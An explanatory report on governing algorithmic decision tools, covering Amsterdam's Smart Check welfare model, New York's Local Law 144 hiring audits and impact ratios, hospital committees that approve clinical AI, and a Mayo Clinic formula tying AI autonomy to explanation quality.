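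When Amsterdam stopped using Smart Check, it went back to a selection process that its own tests had shown to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the journalists that this was "a bit like no decision". The city has promised a report on bias among caseworkers but has postponed it several times. The register entry lists Smart Check as out of use, but as of its last update in September 2025 it still included the claim that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

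### Critics who opposed the tool whatever its scores

Some opponents would have rejected Smart Check even with perfect results. In late 2021 the city consulted its Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates. Members objected to variables such as year of birth, and the city removed some of them. But in March 2022 the council asked the city to end the whole experiment because it affected citizens' fundamental rights. The council argued that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's data to find them was disproportionate.

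The 3 percent figure somewhat understates what the city could have found, since Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes that could leave people in debt. Caseworkers were already reading every application. Still, it is reasonable to ask whether a tool is proportionate before testing it for bias, because an office that would gain little from the tool has little reason to accept even a small risk of discrimination.

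De Zwart made a similar argument to the council in November 2023, saying the city had not shown that the algorithm was useful or necessary enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. He objected more fundamentally to using data about past behaviour to judge what people might do in future. He suggested that the city could instead build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

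Berkers pointed out that many of de Zwart's concerns about hidden bias apply to caseworkers too. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agreed that the existing process discriminated, which she said the council had always maintained. That weakens the case for treating the old process as the safe option, but it doesn't answer the objection to profiling.

Outside groups also disagree. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews algorithms, would allow profiling welfare recipients under strict conditions. Amnesty International's *Algoritmebeleid kan nieuw toeslagenschandaal niet voorkomen* (2023) argues that people in the Netherlands still have too little protection against discriminatory risk profiles, and Amnesty opposes any use of AI for such decisions in social services.

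Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, thought the technical work had obscured political questions about when profiling is justified and what counts as bias. Councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start, so they had no real chance to authorise or reject it beforehand. The city could have asked them in 2019, before it spent anything on measuring fairness.

### How New York calculates the impact ratio

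New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 2023. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes it as the first law of its kind in the United States. The law covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates and "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

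The audit must report an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. For a tool that selects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool recommends 120 of 400 men and 66 of 300 women for interviews, the selection rates are 30 and 22 percent, and the impact ratio for women is 22 divided by 30, or 0.73.

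For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue that this measure can miss bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Say 100 men and 100 women apply and half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. If the 20 highest scores all belong to men and the employer interviews only the top 20, no woman gets an interview.

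The impact ratio is a form of statistical parity. It compares how often a tool selects people from each group, without accounting for whether they could do the job. This is partly unavoidable, because an employer rarely learns how well the candidates it rejected would have performed, whereas Amsterdam could re-investigate applications to find out which flags were wrong.

The result also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. For correct applications that are wrongly flagged, the benefits office's tool has a ratio of 1.85. For correct applications that are left alone, the ratio is 0.98, because the tool leaves alone 95 percent of those from people born abroad and 97.3 percent of the rest. A limit on the first ratio would stop the office from using the tool, but the second ratio makes the two groups look almost equal.

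Auditors have a good deal of freedom in how they work. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules do not settle whether to audit the tool alone or the whole hiring process. An audit of the tool alone could find a ratio of 0.95 even if the interviews that follow reject most of the women. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) built software for these audits, and in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* they list the reliability of the data and the coverage of demographic groups among the problems they met.

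### The four-fifths guideline

The law sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose tool scores 0.73, or 0.30, can publish the figure and keep using the tool if doing so breaks no other law.

Under employment guidelines that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted in 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The hiring tool in the example would fall short at 0.73, and would have to recommend 72 women instead of 66 to reach 0.8. Smart Check's first version would also have fallen short, since it left 47 percent of non-Dutch applicants unflagged compared with 65 percent of Dutch ones, a ratio of 0.72.

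Enforcement agencies use the four-fifths guideline to decide when to look more closely at a hiring method. A ratio above or below 0.8 doesn't by itself determine whether the method is legal. An employer can defend a method that falls below 0.8 by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business, but the applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory method would serve the employer as well.

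Federal agencies are moving away from this approach. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old guidelines on avoiding inadvertent discrimination in hiring. The four-fifths guideline, which most employers and auditors use to interpret published impact ratios, would presumably go with them. Workers could still sue over disparate impact, because Congress wrote such claims into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, but they would have less help from federal agencies.

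### How many employers published audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a separate count of 19 published audits in the law's first six months. By November 2024, researchers knew of 116 audits.

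These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. Some of the 391 may not have used a covered tool, and employers decide for themselves whether the law covers theirs. Under the city's rules, a tool "substantially" assists a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can argue that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several, and an outsider can hardly check that claim. The US government's "principal basis" test has the same problem.

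An employer with a bad ratio has another reason to make that argument. Publishing a ratio of 0.73 might invite a discrimination lawsuit, while the fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one.

The risk of a fine has also been small. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17, as *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports. DCWP had received only two complaints in two years, but that is poor evidence that candidates were content. Staff on the city's helpline correctly directed only three of the auditors' 12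 test calls about the law, and a candidate who never gets a notice may not know that an employer used a tool.

Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It agreed to train staff, write down its enforcement procedures and look for violations without waiting for complaints. The department also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, tells businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement. Better enforcement could produce more audits, but the law still would not let DCWP stop an employer from using a tool with a low ratio.

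### Whether the law should have a pass mark

There are good reasons for leaving one out. A low ratio doesn't show why a tool selects fewer people from one group. The tool may be biased, or it may be checking for a licence that the job legally requires and that fewer applicants in that group hold. Small numbers also make ratios unstable. If a tool picks five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.6, and picking one more woman would raise it to 0.8.

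A pass mark could encourage employers to adjust scores by race or sex until they reach it, which may itself be illegal discrimination. The Federal Trade Commission made a similar argument when it gave up cases based on unequal effects without intent, saying that they effectively require companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. An employer whose tool scores 0.81 might also treat the number as proof of fairness and look no further. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) argues that mathematical tests alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, and adds checks on an employer's governance and risk assessment to the audit the law requires.

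These are good arguments against automatic refusal, but they don't justify a rule under which no result has consequences. Disclosure can work if employers publish their results and candidates, journalists or lawyers act on them. In New York most employers didn't publish, so there was little to act on. Amsterdam had no fixed pass mark either, but its test still led to a refusal. Its staff expected the city to cancel the project if they couldn't correct the bias, and an elected official had the power to stop it and did. A hiring manager at a private company has no comparable reason to stop using a tool that saves time.

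New York could adopt a rule between disclosure and automatic refusal, modelled on the four-fifths guideline. An employer whose tool had a ratio below 0.8 on a large enough sample would have to stop using it unless the employer could show that the tool predicts job performance and that no available alternative does so with a smaller gap. This test would allow the licence check but not a tool that favoured men for no reason related to the work. The city would also have to limit employers' freedom to decide that their tools are not covered, because an employer that never commissions an audit has no ratio to compare with the threshold.

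## Hospital committees that approve clinical AI

At Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, a committee evaluates clinical algorithms before and after staff begin using them, and it can reject them. An employer in New York, by contrast, can start using a hiring tool without permission. The committee's review form groups the evidence under headings close to the OECD's principles, including safety, fairness and transparency. Committees like this one have real authority over which systems are approved, but they set few fixed thresholds and rely mostly on professional judgement.

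### Why a regulator's clearance is not enough

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI that counts as a medical device. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) reports that many administrative and note-writing tools fall outside the FDA's authority, and that some fall outside federal regulation altogether. For those tools, the hospital may be the only check on the vendor.

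The public evidence behind a listed device can also be limited. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* (Liu and Liu, 2026) cites a review of 903 AI devices on the FDA's list, of which 505 reported a clinical performance study. Only 41 of those studies were prospective, meaning they followed new patients instead of using old records, and only 12 were randomised. Vendors may have done other studies they never published.

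Even a well-tested device can perform differently in another hospital. Ngwu (2026), in *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, points out that a threshold developed among patients referred to a specialist centre may cause too many false alarms in primary care, where fewer people have the disease. Suppose a model catches 80 percent of true cases and wrongly flags 10 percent of everyone else. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 have the disease, it flags 170, and 80 of those flags (47 percent) are right. If only 20 of the 1,000 have the disease, the same model flags 114 and only 16 (14 percent) are right, so doctors there would soon learn to ignore it.

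A well-known failure was the Epic Sepsis Model, which the records company Epic sold to many hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Bridging the governance gap in health artificial intelligence* (Cary, Russell and colleagues, 2026) cites an outside test in which the model was poor at distinguishing patients who developed sepsis from those who did not, and its risk estimates did not match how often sepsis occurred.

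Hospitals differ on whether to retest products that the FDA has already reviewed. UW Health in Wisconsin may exempt an FDA-approved device if the hospital cannot modify the model and its performance is already well understood, according to *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*. The paper's example is software that reads retinal images for diabetic eye disease. Duke Health's draft review form, *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024), calls for test results from Duke's own systems even for cleared algorithms. Duke's approach takes more staff time but seems safer, because even a device that nobody can modify may be used on a different mix of patients than it was tested on.

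### The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, issued guidance on the responsible use of AI in 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI). *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) summarises the guidance as calling for management according to risk, a governance team drawn from several professions, clear accountability, data protection, openness with patients and continuous monitoring. These are all things a hospital should have or do, rather than measured results that a tool must achieve.

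According to Joyce and colleagues, the guidance's definition of a safety event includes unsafe recommendations, declining performance and near misses, so a hospital does not need to wait for an injury before it investigates. CHAI also publishes a tool that sorts AI systems into low, medium and high risk, based on patient safety and on the technology and data involved. This initial sorting is meant to show where a fuller assessment is needed.

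### One model's path through a committee

Duke has an in-house model that watches patient records for early signs of deterioration, according to MedCity News. Suppose another hospital wants to buy a similar model from a vendor. In this invented case, the hospital divides the work much as the published programmes recommend:

| Step | Main principle | Who decides | What they must settle |
|---|---|---|---|
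| Intake | Accountability | Governance staff | Whether the tool has an owner and a real problem to solve |
| Risk tier | Safety | Governance staff | How much review it needs |
| Local validation | Safety, equity | Clinical and data specialists | Whether it works on the hospital's own patients |
| Silent trial | Safety | The same specialists | Whether it works on live data, with a manageable number of alerts |
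| Approval | Human oversight, transparency | Full committee | Whether to use it, where, and on what conditions |
| Monitoring | Safety, equity | Clinical owner, reporting to the committee | Whether the results call for action |
| Withdrawal | Accountability | Committee, or a safety officer in an emergency | Whether to restrict, pause or end its use |

At intake, the hospital names two owners for each AI tool. Joyce and colleagues recommend one who knows the clinical work and one who knows the technology, even when a vendor supplies the tool. The owners enter the model in a searchable inventory with its purpose and intended users. Duke uses a single intake process for all technology decisions and adds oversight when AI is involved, according to healthsystemCIO's *Duke Health Tightens AI Governance, Scales Pilots* (2025). A single process makes it harder to overlook AI that is included in an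 ordinary software purchase.

The staff also ask what problem the model would solve. Of the 19 governance frameworks that Alami and colleagues reviewed, 14 call for asking this question, but none gives a method for answering it. If nurses already spot most deteriorating patients in time, even an accurate model may add little.

Next, the staff decide how much review the model needs. Duke's triage ranges from no further review to evaluation by the full committee. The full committee should evaluate a model that influences which patients a doctor sees urgently, because a missed case could be fatal.

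Specialists validate a model locally by running it on the hospital's past records. UW Health requires tests on its own data and has clinicians review the results. It considers accuracy and operational measures, such as how often the model raises an alarm and how many patients staff must work up for each case they find. Duke suggests checking the tool against the charts of a small, representative group of patients. Reading charts can reveal that a model has learned the wrong thing. Hussein and colleagues describe a public set of chest images in which 80 percent of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube in place. A model trained on those images might learn to detect the tube, which would make it useless for finding patients who still need one.

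The specialists also compare groups of patients. Joyce and colleagues treat bias as a safety problem. They cite earlier analyses in which models trained on skewed data underestimated the risk to non-white patients, so those patients had fewer alerts and were treated later.

### The silent trial and the choice of a cut-off

In a silent trial, the model runs on current patients but staff do not see its output. This tests the model on data as they arrive, including gaps and delays that may have been corrected in old records. Duke makes silent evaluation one of its four phases, according to *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*. Stanford has run several models this way inside its live records system, using software described in *DEPLOYR*. However, only three of the frameworks in Alami and colleagues' review recommend the method.

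Suppose the silent trial lasts 30 days and covers 3,000 patients, 150 of whom deteriorate. The model flags 400 patients, including 105 of the 150. That is about 13 alerts a day, and at 15 minutes each they would take more than three hours of nurses' time, when the nurses have only two. Raising the cut-off reduces the alerts to 240, or eight a day, which would take exactly two hours. But the model then catches only 84 of the patients who deteriorate, so 21 more would have to rely on ordinary checks.

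At the lower cut-off, the model had caught 15 of the 30 deteriorating patients who spoke little English (50 percent) and 90 of the other 120 (75 percent). Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large in groups of that size. The gap may exist because the model draws on nurses' notes, which contain less information about patients who cannot easily describe their symptoms.

The committee could hire more nurses, accept the higher cut-off, or refuse the model. It could also approve the model for some wards only, and require nurses to keep checking patients who speak little English on a fixed schedule, whatever their score. Neither the principles nor the accuracy figures determine which option is right.

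### Approval, monitoring and withdrawal

Duke states its test for refusing a tool in words rather than as a score. In Duke University's *Duke’s Human Approach to AI in Health Care*, the head of Duke's evaluation programme says that if the answers about a tool are unclear, or it creates more risk than benefit, "we do not move forward". Uncertainty counts against the tool, whereas on Canada's questionnaire an unknown answer about risk can lower the score.

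Ngwu gives a longer list of reasons to withhold approval. A hospital should not deploy a tool if its inputs are unreliable, its risk estimates do not fit the local population, important risks to a subgroup remain unresolved, or its output does not lead to a justifiable clinical response. The hospital should delay deployment if nobody knows who receives the alert or if staff cannot act on it in time. Strengths in other areas cannot make up for any of these problems. But Ngwu sets no numerical thresholds, so a committee still has to decide when a subgroup's risk counts as unresolved.

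If the committee approved the deterioration model, it would set written conditions stating who receives each alert, how quickly that person must respond, and how to record a disagreement with the model. Experiments on human reviewers give the committee reason to also test this arrangement, because the silent trial cannot show how nurses behave once they see the scores.

Joyce and colleagues want the team that oversees a deployment to be separate from the team that runs it, if possible. This matters most after approval, when the people who championed the model would otherwise judge whether it had failed.

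Cary and colleagues propose reviews after 30 and 90 days and then every quarter, covering accuracy, differences between groups, workload and changes in the data. They added the schedule because the National Academy of Medicine's 2025 code of conduct for health AI calls for monitoring but doesn't specify how often to do it or what result should trigger action. Alami and colleagues found that 16 of the 19 frameworks include monitoring, but only two extend it to costs, staff satisfaction and equity in care.

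Accuracy figures will not show every problem, and patients can't easily report one because they rarely know that a model was involved. Joyce and colleagues suggest adding an AI flag to the hospital's existing incident reports, so that someone who understands the model reads the flagged ones. Staff could also press a button to report an output that looks strange.

A hospital needs to plan for withdrawing a model before becoming dependent on it. On its form, Duke asks for the criteria for retiring or updating a tool as part of the case for using it. Liu and Liu advise hospitals to secure contractual rights to pause a vendor's product, go back to an earlier version and see records of changes. They also advise restricting or declining the product if the vendor refuses terms essential for review.

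### Where committees use numbers

Duke's form requires a lot of evidence but sets no minimum accuracy or maximum gap between groups. The committee decides whether the evidence is good enough.

Some hospital systems state a threshold, but usually for individual outputs. *From principles to practice* (Liu, Chen and Ko, 2026) describes a model at Chi Mei Medical Center in Taiwan that predicts whether a patient's blood pressure will drop dangerously during dialysis within the next hour. The model marks a patient as higher risk above a score of 0.35511, which the dashboard rescales to 0.50 to make it easier for staff to read. In testing, that cut-off caught 85.8 percent of the drops and correctly cleared 85.8 percent of the other cases. Nurses can use the threshold to decide when a patient needs attention, but a committee would still need a separate standard to judge whether 85.8 percent is enough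 to approve the model.

*AEGIS* describes an approval scheme that uses thresholds. The scheme compares a model's performance with fixed minimums and with an earlier reference result, then returns one of four decisions: approve, approve with conditions, send for clinical review, or reject. In a test on a sepsis model, the scheme returned all four decisions over successive rounds. One round resulted in conditional approval because the data had shifted between sites, and another resulted in clinical review because performance had dropped below the reference.

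Such a scheme prevents a committee from quietly lowering its standards for a tool that a senior doctor likes. The argument for judgement is that the right threshold depends on local facts. The hospital in the example could use the lower cut-off if it had another 80 minutes of nursing time a day, and a national threshold would not reflect that. A sensible compromise would be for each committee to write down its minimum results before it sees the trial data and explain any departure from them.

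### How many hospitals test their AI

Most US hospitals use predictive models, but only about two-thirds evaluate them for accuracy and half for bias, according to Hussein and colleagues. These figures do not measure how thorough the evaluations were. A hospital might truthfully answer that it tests for bias even if it compared error rates between men and women only once, three years ago.

Many hospitals lack the staff for a process like Duke's. Hussein and colleagues examined 29 articles on governing health AI and found that the guidance mostly suits large academic centres with their own data scientists. They propose a five-level scale, from improvised arrangements to leading practice, so that a small hospital can choose a realistic target. The scale would help a small hospital plan, but a bad model poses the same risk to its patients as to Duke's. A hospital that cannot test a high-risk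 tool should probably use another institution's expertise or do without the tool.

The published numbers are little help in judging how strict even well-documented programmes are. Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight* reports that a committee and three specialist subcommittees were overseeing 52 algorithms. That count does not separate tools the committee approved unchanged from those it sent back, and a tool it refused might not appear at all. If Duke and others published their refusals and reasons, smaller hospitals could avoid repeating the same reviews.

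There is also little evidence that governance changes what happens on the wards. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* examined nurses in Romania. Use of the system in line with hospital procedure was 22.2 percent where the ward had none of four governance supports and 83.3 percent where it had all four. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, the association was no longer statistically significant. The adjusted result is compatible with each extra support raising the odds of correct use substantially or lowering them slightly.

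### When the institution is not ready

A model can pass every technical test and still fail because the institution cannot use it. In *Beyond Model Readiness*, Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026) studied two tools in a large public school system. One estimates young children's body measurements from photographs to identify those who may need help, and the other analyses children reading aloud for signs of learning difficulties. Both showed technical promise and then stalled.

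Developers had an early version of the photograph tool within two months, but collecting data from more schools took more than six months longer because each site had to agree. There also had to be somewhere to refer the children the tool identified. For the reading tool, internal reviewers demanded referral routes, limits on who could see the risk scores, and safeguards against labelling children. Legara and colleagues conclude that a lack of approvals, qualified reviewers and referral routes held the tools back more than model quality did.

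Two cases from one school system are a small basis for that conclusion, and the contrast it draws with model quality is too sharp. A main reason for holding back the photograph tool was that its training data covered too narrow a range of children. The institution had been slow to supply the data, which led to a model that might not work for everyone.

Their framework has five parts: approvals and daily operations, data, human oversight, funding, and law. The outcome is one of four stages: not ready, internal validation, limited pilot, or broader deployment. Some gaps should stop a project, while others should only limit its scope. In the deterioration example, a hospital with no rapid-response team at night might limit a pilot to wards with their own night doctor, however accurate the model was. Legara and colleagues set no scores because two cases are too few to justify them.

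A hospital in China's Hebei province had a similar problem with authority. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* (Tian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 months of the hospital's records on three AI services, used for questioning patients before appointments, cancer treatment decisions and drug dosing. The hospital temporarily suspended one service because it was unclear who had authority to decide on model updates. The patient-questioning service ran for more than 12 months and completed over 24,000 interactions, which shows that staff kept it going but not that patients benefited.

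Tian and colleagues argue that a hospital cannot work out all its governance in advance, because many gaps become visible only when people use a system. Ngwu, by contrast, would delay deployment until responsibilities are clear. Hebei's experience supports starting small, but the question of who may update a model is predictable, and a hospital with an intake process like Duke's would ask it before any patient was involved. Learning through use is easier to defend for problems that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

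### Whether a committee's approval is enough

If the committee accepts the higher cut-off for the deterioration model, it decides that 21 more patients a month will deteriorate without an alert so that nurses can keep up with the remaining alerts. Liu and Liu call such a choice an "unclaimed decision" if nobody clearly takes responsibility for justifying it to the public. That could happen here if the vendor considers the cut-off the hospital's business and the committee considers it a technical setting.

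Liu and Liu distinguish institutional approval from public authorization. A regulator can clear a device, an ethics board can rule on a project, and a committee can approve its use. Each answers a different question, and in their view all three together still do not establish that the hospital is entitled to make this trade-off on its patients' behalf. They would require three things as a minimum:

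- people affected by the tool can find out that the hospital uses it
- they have a say before the hospital settles the tool's purpose and conditions
- a named person or body outside the team running the tool can trigger a formal review

The hospital would then answer five questions: whether the tool serves a purpose the hospital can defend publicly, who benefits and who bears the burdens, whether anyone is excluded, whether patients have a real choice and a way to challenge the result, and whether the approval remains justified over time. In this test too, a good answer to one question cannot offset a bad answer to another. A bad answer leads to further justification, changes or review, but not automatically to refusal.

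The demands increase when the effects are more serious, more widespread and harder to reverse, and when patients have less choice. For the most consequential tools, Liu and Liu propose giving representatives of affected people the power to make a hospital reconsider or pause. A small clinic could instead consult its existing patient advisory group and interview a sample of patients.

Hospitals can approve a tool without most of this. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a hospital whose ethics committee classified a language-model project as a practice study, which allowed live use without a formal trial protocol. The medical leadership then authorised the project. Lawyers, security staff and clinicians helped design the governance, and a one-hour review session was held before launch. Because the tool was optional and left clinical decisions unchanged,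 Liu and Liu's scheme might require little more than an abbreviated review. The deterioration model is different because no patient on the ward could realistically opt out of its effect on nurses' attention.

One argument against requiring public authorization for clinical AI is that hospitals already make similar decisions without it. They buy scanners, write triage protocols and decide how many nurses work at night, and each choice affects who gets care first. Doctors have professional duties, and patients can complain or sue. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, places AI within this system. It compares guidance on AI training to how hospitals use specialty certification and their own checks to judge a surgeon's competence. On this argument, a separate process for AI would take time and money and could delay a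 tool that saves lives.

Liu and Liu acknowledge that their requirements could cause delay, duplicate existing oversight and favour large institutions, and that nobody has tested the framework. They cite a 2023 US survey in which 62.7 percent of adults said it was "very true" that being notified about AI in their care was important. This supports telling patients when AI is used, but it isn't evidence for giving their representatives the power to pause a tool.

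The reply is a strong argument against treating AI as a special case. If a hospital can set a paper triage rule without consulting patients, it is hard to see why putting the same rule into software should change that. But perhaps hospitals should also justify a paper rule more openly when it moves some patients down the queue. The SAGES paper recommends including patients on the governance committee, so the remaining disagreement is largely about when they join and how much power they have. A patient who joins after the doctors have chosen the cut-off can comment on the 21 missed alerts but may be unable to change the cut-off.

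Giving patient representatives the power to pause the model would need careful limits, because a pause could also harm people. It is easier to justify requiring the hospital to list the model on its website, ask its patient advisory group about the trade-off before choosing a cut-off, and let its safety office reopen the decision. The model affects every patient on a ward, and these steps would take little work compared with a 30-day silent trial.

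## A formula that ties an AI's autonomy to its transparency

After a hospital committee approves a predictive model, someone still has to decide which of its predictions staff may act on without reviewing them first. In November 2026, Yu, Collaco and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, proposed a formula for this decision in *Governing Clinical AI Deployment*. They based it on one reading of the transparency principle, that a system with good explanations may deserve more freedom than an opaque one. When they tested the formula on the records of intensive care patients, its transparency part made almost no difference to which predictions needed review.

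The researchers use "autonomy" to mean permission for a model to give recommendations within a supervised clinical workflow. Doctors would still run the ward, but nobody would have to check each prediction that passed.

### The score and the threshold

The formula uses three numbers between 0 and 1.

*C* is calibrated confidence. In the main test, a model estimates the probability that a patient will stay in intensive care for more than 72 hours. If the estimate is 0.216, the model predicts a shorter stay, with a confidence of 1 − 0.216 = 0.784. Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so about 80 of every 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.80 should be correct. Raw model scores are often miscalibrated. Yu and colleagues adjusted theirs using real outcomes, which left an average gap of about 3 percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

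*E* is explanation quality. Software scores the short text that accompanies each prediction, mostly on its wording. It checks how closely the text matches the patient's data, how many causal terms and clinical keywords it contains, whether it mentions uncertainty, and whether it is 10 to 80 words long. Fidelity to the model made up 10 percent of the score, but this component was zero in every analysis because the researchers' software never received the model it was supposed to examine.

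*S*, or guideline alignment, measures how well the output agrees with clinical knowledge. The software compares the output with simplified guideline statements for four intensive care situations. Yu and colleagues call this method a placeholder for a proper measure.

The trust score *T* combines the three:

*T* = 0.60*C* + 0.24*E* + 0.16*S*

Staff may use a prediction without review if *T* is at least 0.5 + 0.2(1 − *E*). This threshold is 0.5 for a perfect explanation and 0.7 for a worthless one, so a better explanation both raises the score and lowers the threshold. Moving every *E* to the left-hand side gives a simpler test:

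0.60*C* + 0.24*E* + 0.16*S* ≥ 0.70 − 0.20*E*

0.60*C* + 0.44*E* + 0.16*S* ≥ 0.70

The rule is compensatory, meaning that a good explanation can make up for low confidence. With *S* at 0.666, a prediction with a confidence of 0.65 passes if *E* is 0.5, while a prediction with a confidence of 0.75 fails if *E* is 0.3. If both confidences are well calibrated, the approved prediction has a 35 percent chance of being wrong, and the one sent to a doctor has a 25 percent chance.

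That could still be sensible if explanations help identify errors that confidence alone would miss. Suppose that 35 of every 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.65 are wrong, but only 10 of every 100 of those with good explanations are. Staff would then be right to trust the well-explained ones more. Including *E* in a rule about single predictions is justified only if it can separate correct predictions from wrong ones in this way.

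### Two patients

In the main test, *E* averaged 0.374 and *S* averaged 0.666. Together they contribute 0.271 to the left-hand side, so the confidence term must contribute at least the remaining 0.429. Dividing that by 0.60 gives a minimum confidence of about 0.715.

One patient in the paper was 59 and had very high creatinine (a sign of poor kidney function) and an order for drugs to raise blood pressure. The model put the probability of a long stay at 0.427, so it predicted a short stay with confidence 0.573. The left-hand side comes to 0.60 × 0.573 + 0.271 = 0.615, which is below 0.70, so the rule sent the prediction to review. The prediction was wrong, as the patient stayed longer than 72 hours.

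Another patient was 77, with normal kidney function and normal vital signs. The model predicted a short stay with a confidence of 0.784, and the left-hand side came to 0.742. The prediction passed, but this patient also stayed longer than 72 hours. The explanations for the two patients scored almost the same, so the scores did not reveal that the second prediction was wrong.

### What the tests found

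Yu and colleagues used three sets of intensive care records, with 5,000 patients from each. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV cover different periods at the same Boston hospital, and eICU covers about 200 US hospitals. For the main test, the researchers trained a model on 4,000 MIMIC-IV patients and applied the rule to another 1,000. The model was wrong about 222 of those 1,000.

The rule let 765 predictions through and sent 235 to review. The table compares it with two alternatives that send the same number to review. The last row assumes that reviewers correct 80 percent of the errors they receive, which is optimistic given the experiments on human oversight.

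| | Trust formula | Least confident reviewed | Random review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors used without review | 141 | 140 | 170 |
| Errors sent to review | 81 | 82 | 52 |
| Errors left after review | 157.2 | 156.4 | 180.4 |

The formula clearly beats random review, but so does a rule that uses only confidence. The two made the same decision for all but six of the 1,000 patients. They also matched on every decision in 18 further tests with different data, outcomes and types of model. Those tests add little because each used the same average *E* and *S* for every patient, so neither value could change the order in which predictions went to review.

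The weights did no better. Yu and colleagues had chosen 0.60, 0.24 and 0.16 with a search that used placeholder values instead of measured error rates. When they repeated the search with real outcomes, it gave all the weight to confidence and none to explanations or guidelines. They could discover this because they had chosen an outcome to check the weights against. Canada's Treasury Board also set the weights of its questionnaire by judgement, but it has published no comparable test of them against outcomes.

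The rule accepted 141 of the model's 222 errors (64 percent), although the stated target was to accept fewer than 2 percent of wrong predictions. Reviewing the least confident predictions cannot catch these errors, because the model gave them fairly high confidence scores.

### Why explanation quality hardly varied

The software built each explanation from a template. The features that appeared in the text determined the score, and they depended mainly on the model and hardly at all on the patient. Across the 1,000 patients, *E* had a standard deviation of 0.011, compared with 0.113 for *C*. With the weights in the simplified test, a typical difference in confidence between two patients moves the result about 14 times as much as a typical difference in explanation quality.

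*E* did differ between models, and the difference had a large effect. The table shows three models that predict long stays from the MIMIC-IV records. The AUC is the chance that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who had a long stay than for one who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model | AUC | *E* | Minimum confidence | Used without review | Error rate among those |
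|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.780 | 0.249 | 0.809 | 37.4% | 13.2% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.806 | 0.250 | 0.808 | 39.1% | 9.0% |
| Neural network | 0.765 | 0.400 | 0.700 | 60.1% | 16.6% |

The neural network had the lowest AUC but received the most autonomy because its template text scored higher. The formula set a lower confidence requirement for the network, which accounts for part of its higher error rate.

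Small technical choices could also change how much autonomy a model received. When the researchers changed how they filled in missing patient data, the neural network's *E* rose from 0.30 to 0.40, and the share of its predictions that passed rose from 52.1 to 60.1 percent. For the logistic regression, 76.5 percent of predictions passed in the main test but only 37.4 percent in the table above, with nearly the same AUC, mainly because *E* averaged 0.374 in the main test and 0.249 in the table's analysis. A hospital that adopted the formula could therefore double the number of unreviewed predictions without improving the model or giving doctors a better explanation of its predictions.

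The 0.2 in the threshold is adjustable, and Yu and colleagues describe it as a governance lever. A hospital could raise it to be stricter about opaque systems. At 0.4, however, no prediction passed in 15 of the 18 tests. With *E* near 0.25, even a prediction with a confidence of 1 fails, so the hospital would have banned the system without realizing it.

### What the physicians thought of the explanations

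Even if *E* varied between patients, it would be a good measure only if it tracked something doctors value. Three physicians rated the explanations for 50 cases on a five-point scale. Their average rating for clinical usefulness was 2.07, and the correlation between their ratings and *E* was −0.15, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Fifty cases are too few to rule out a weak positive relationship.

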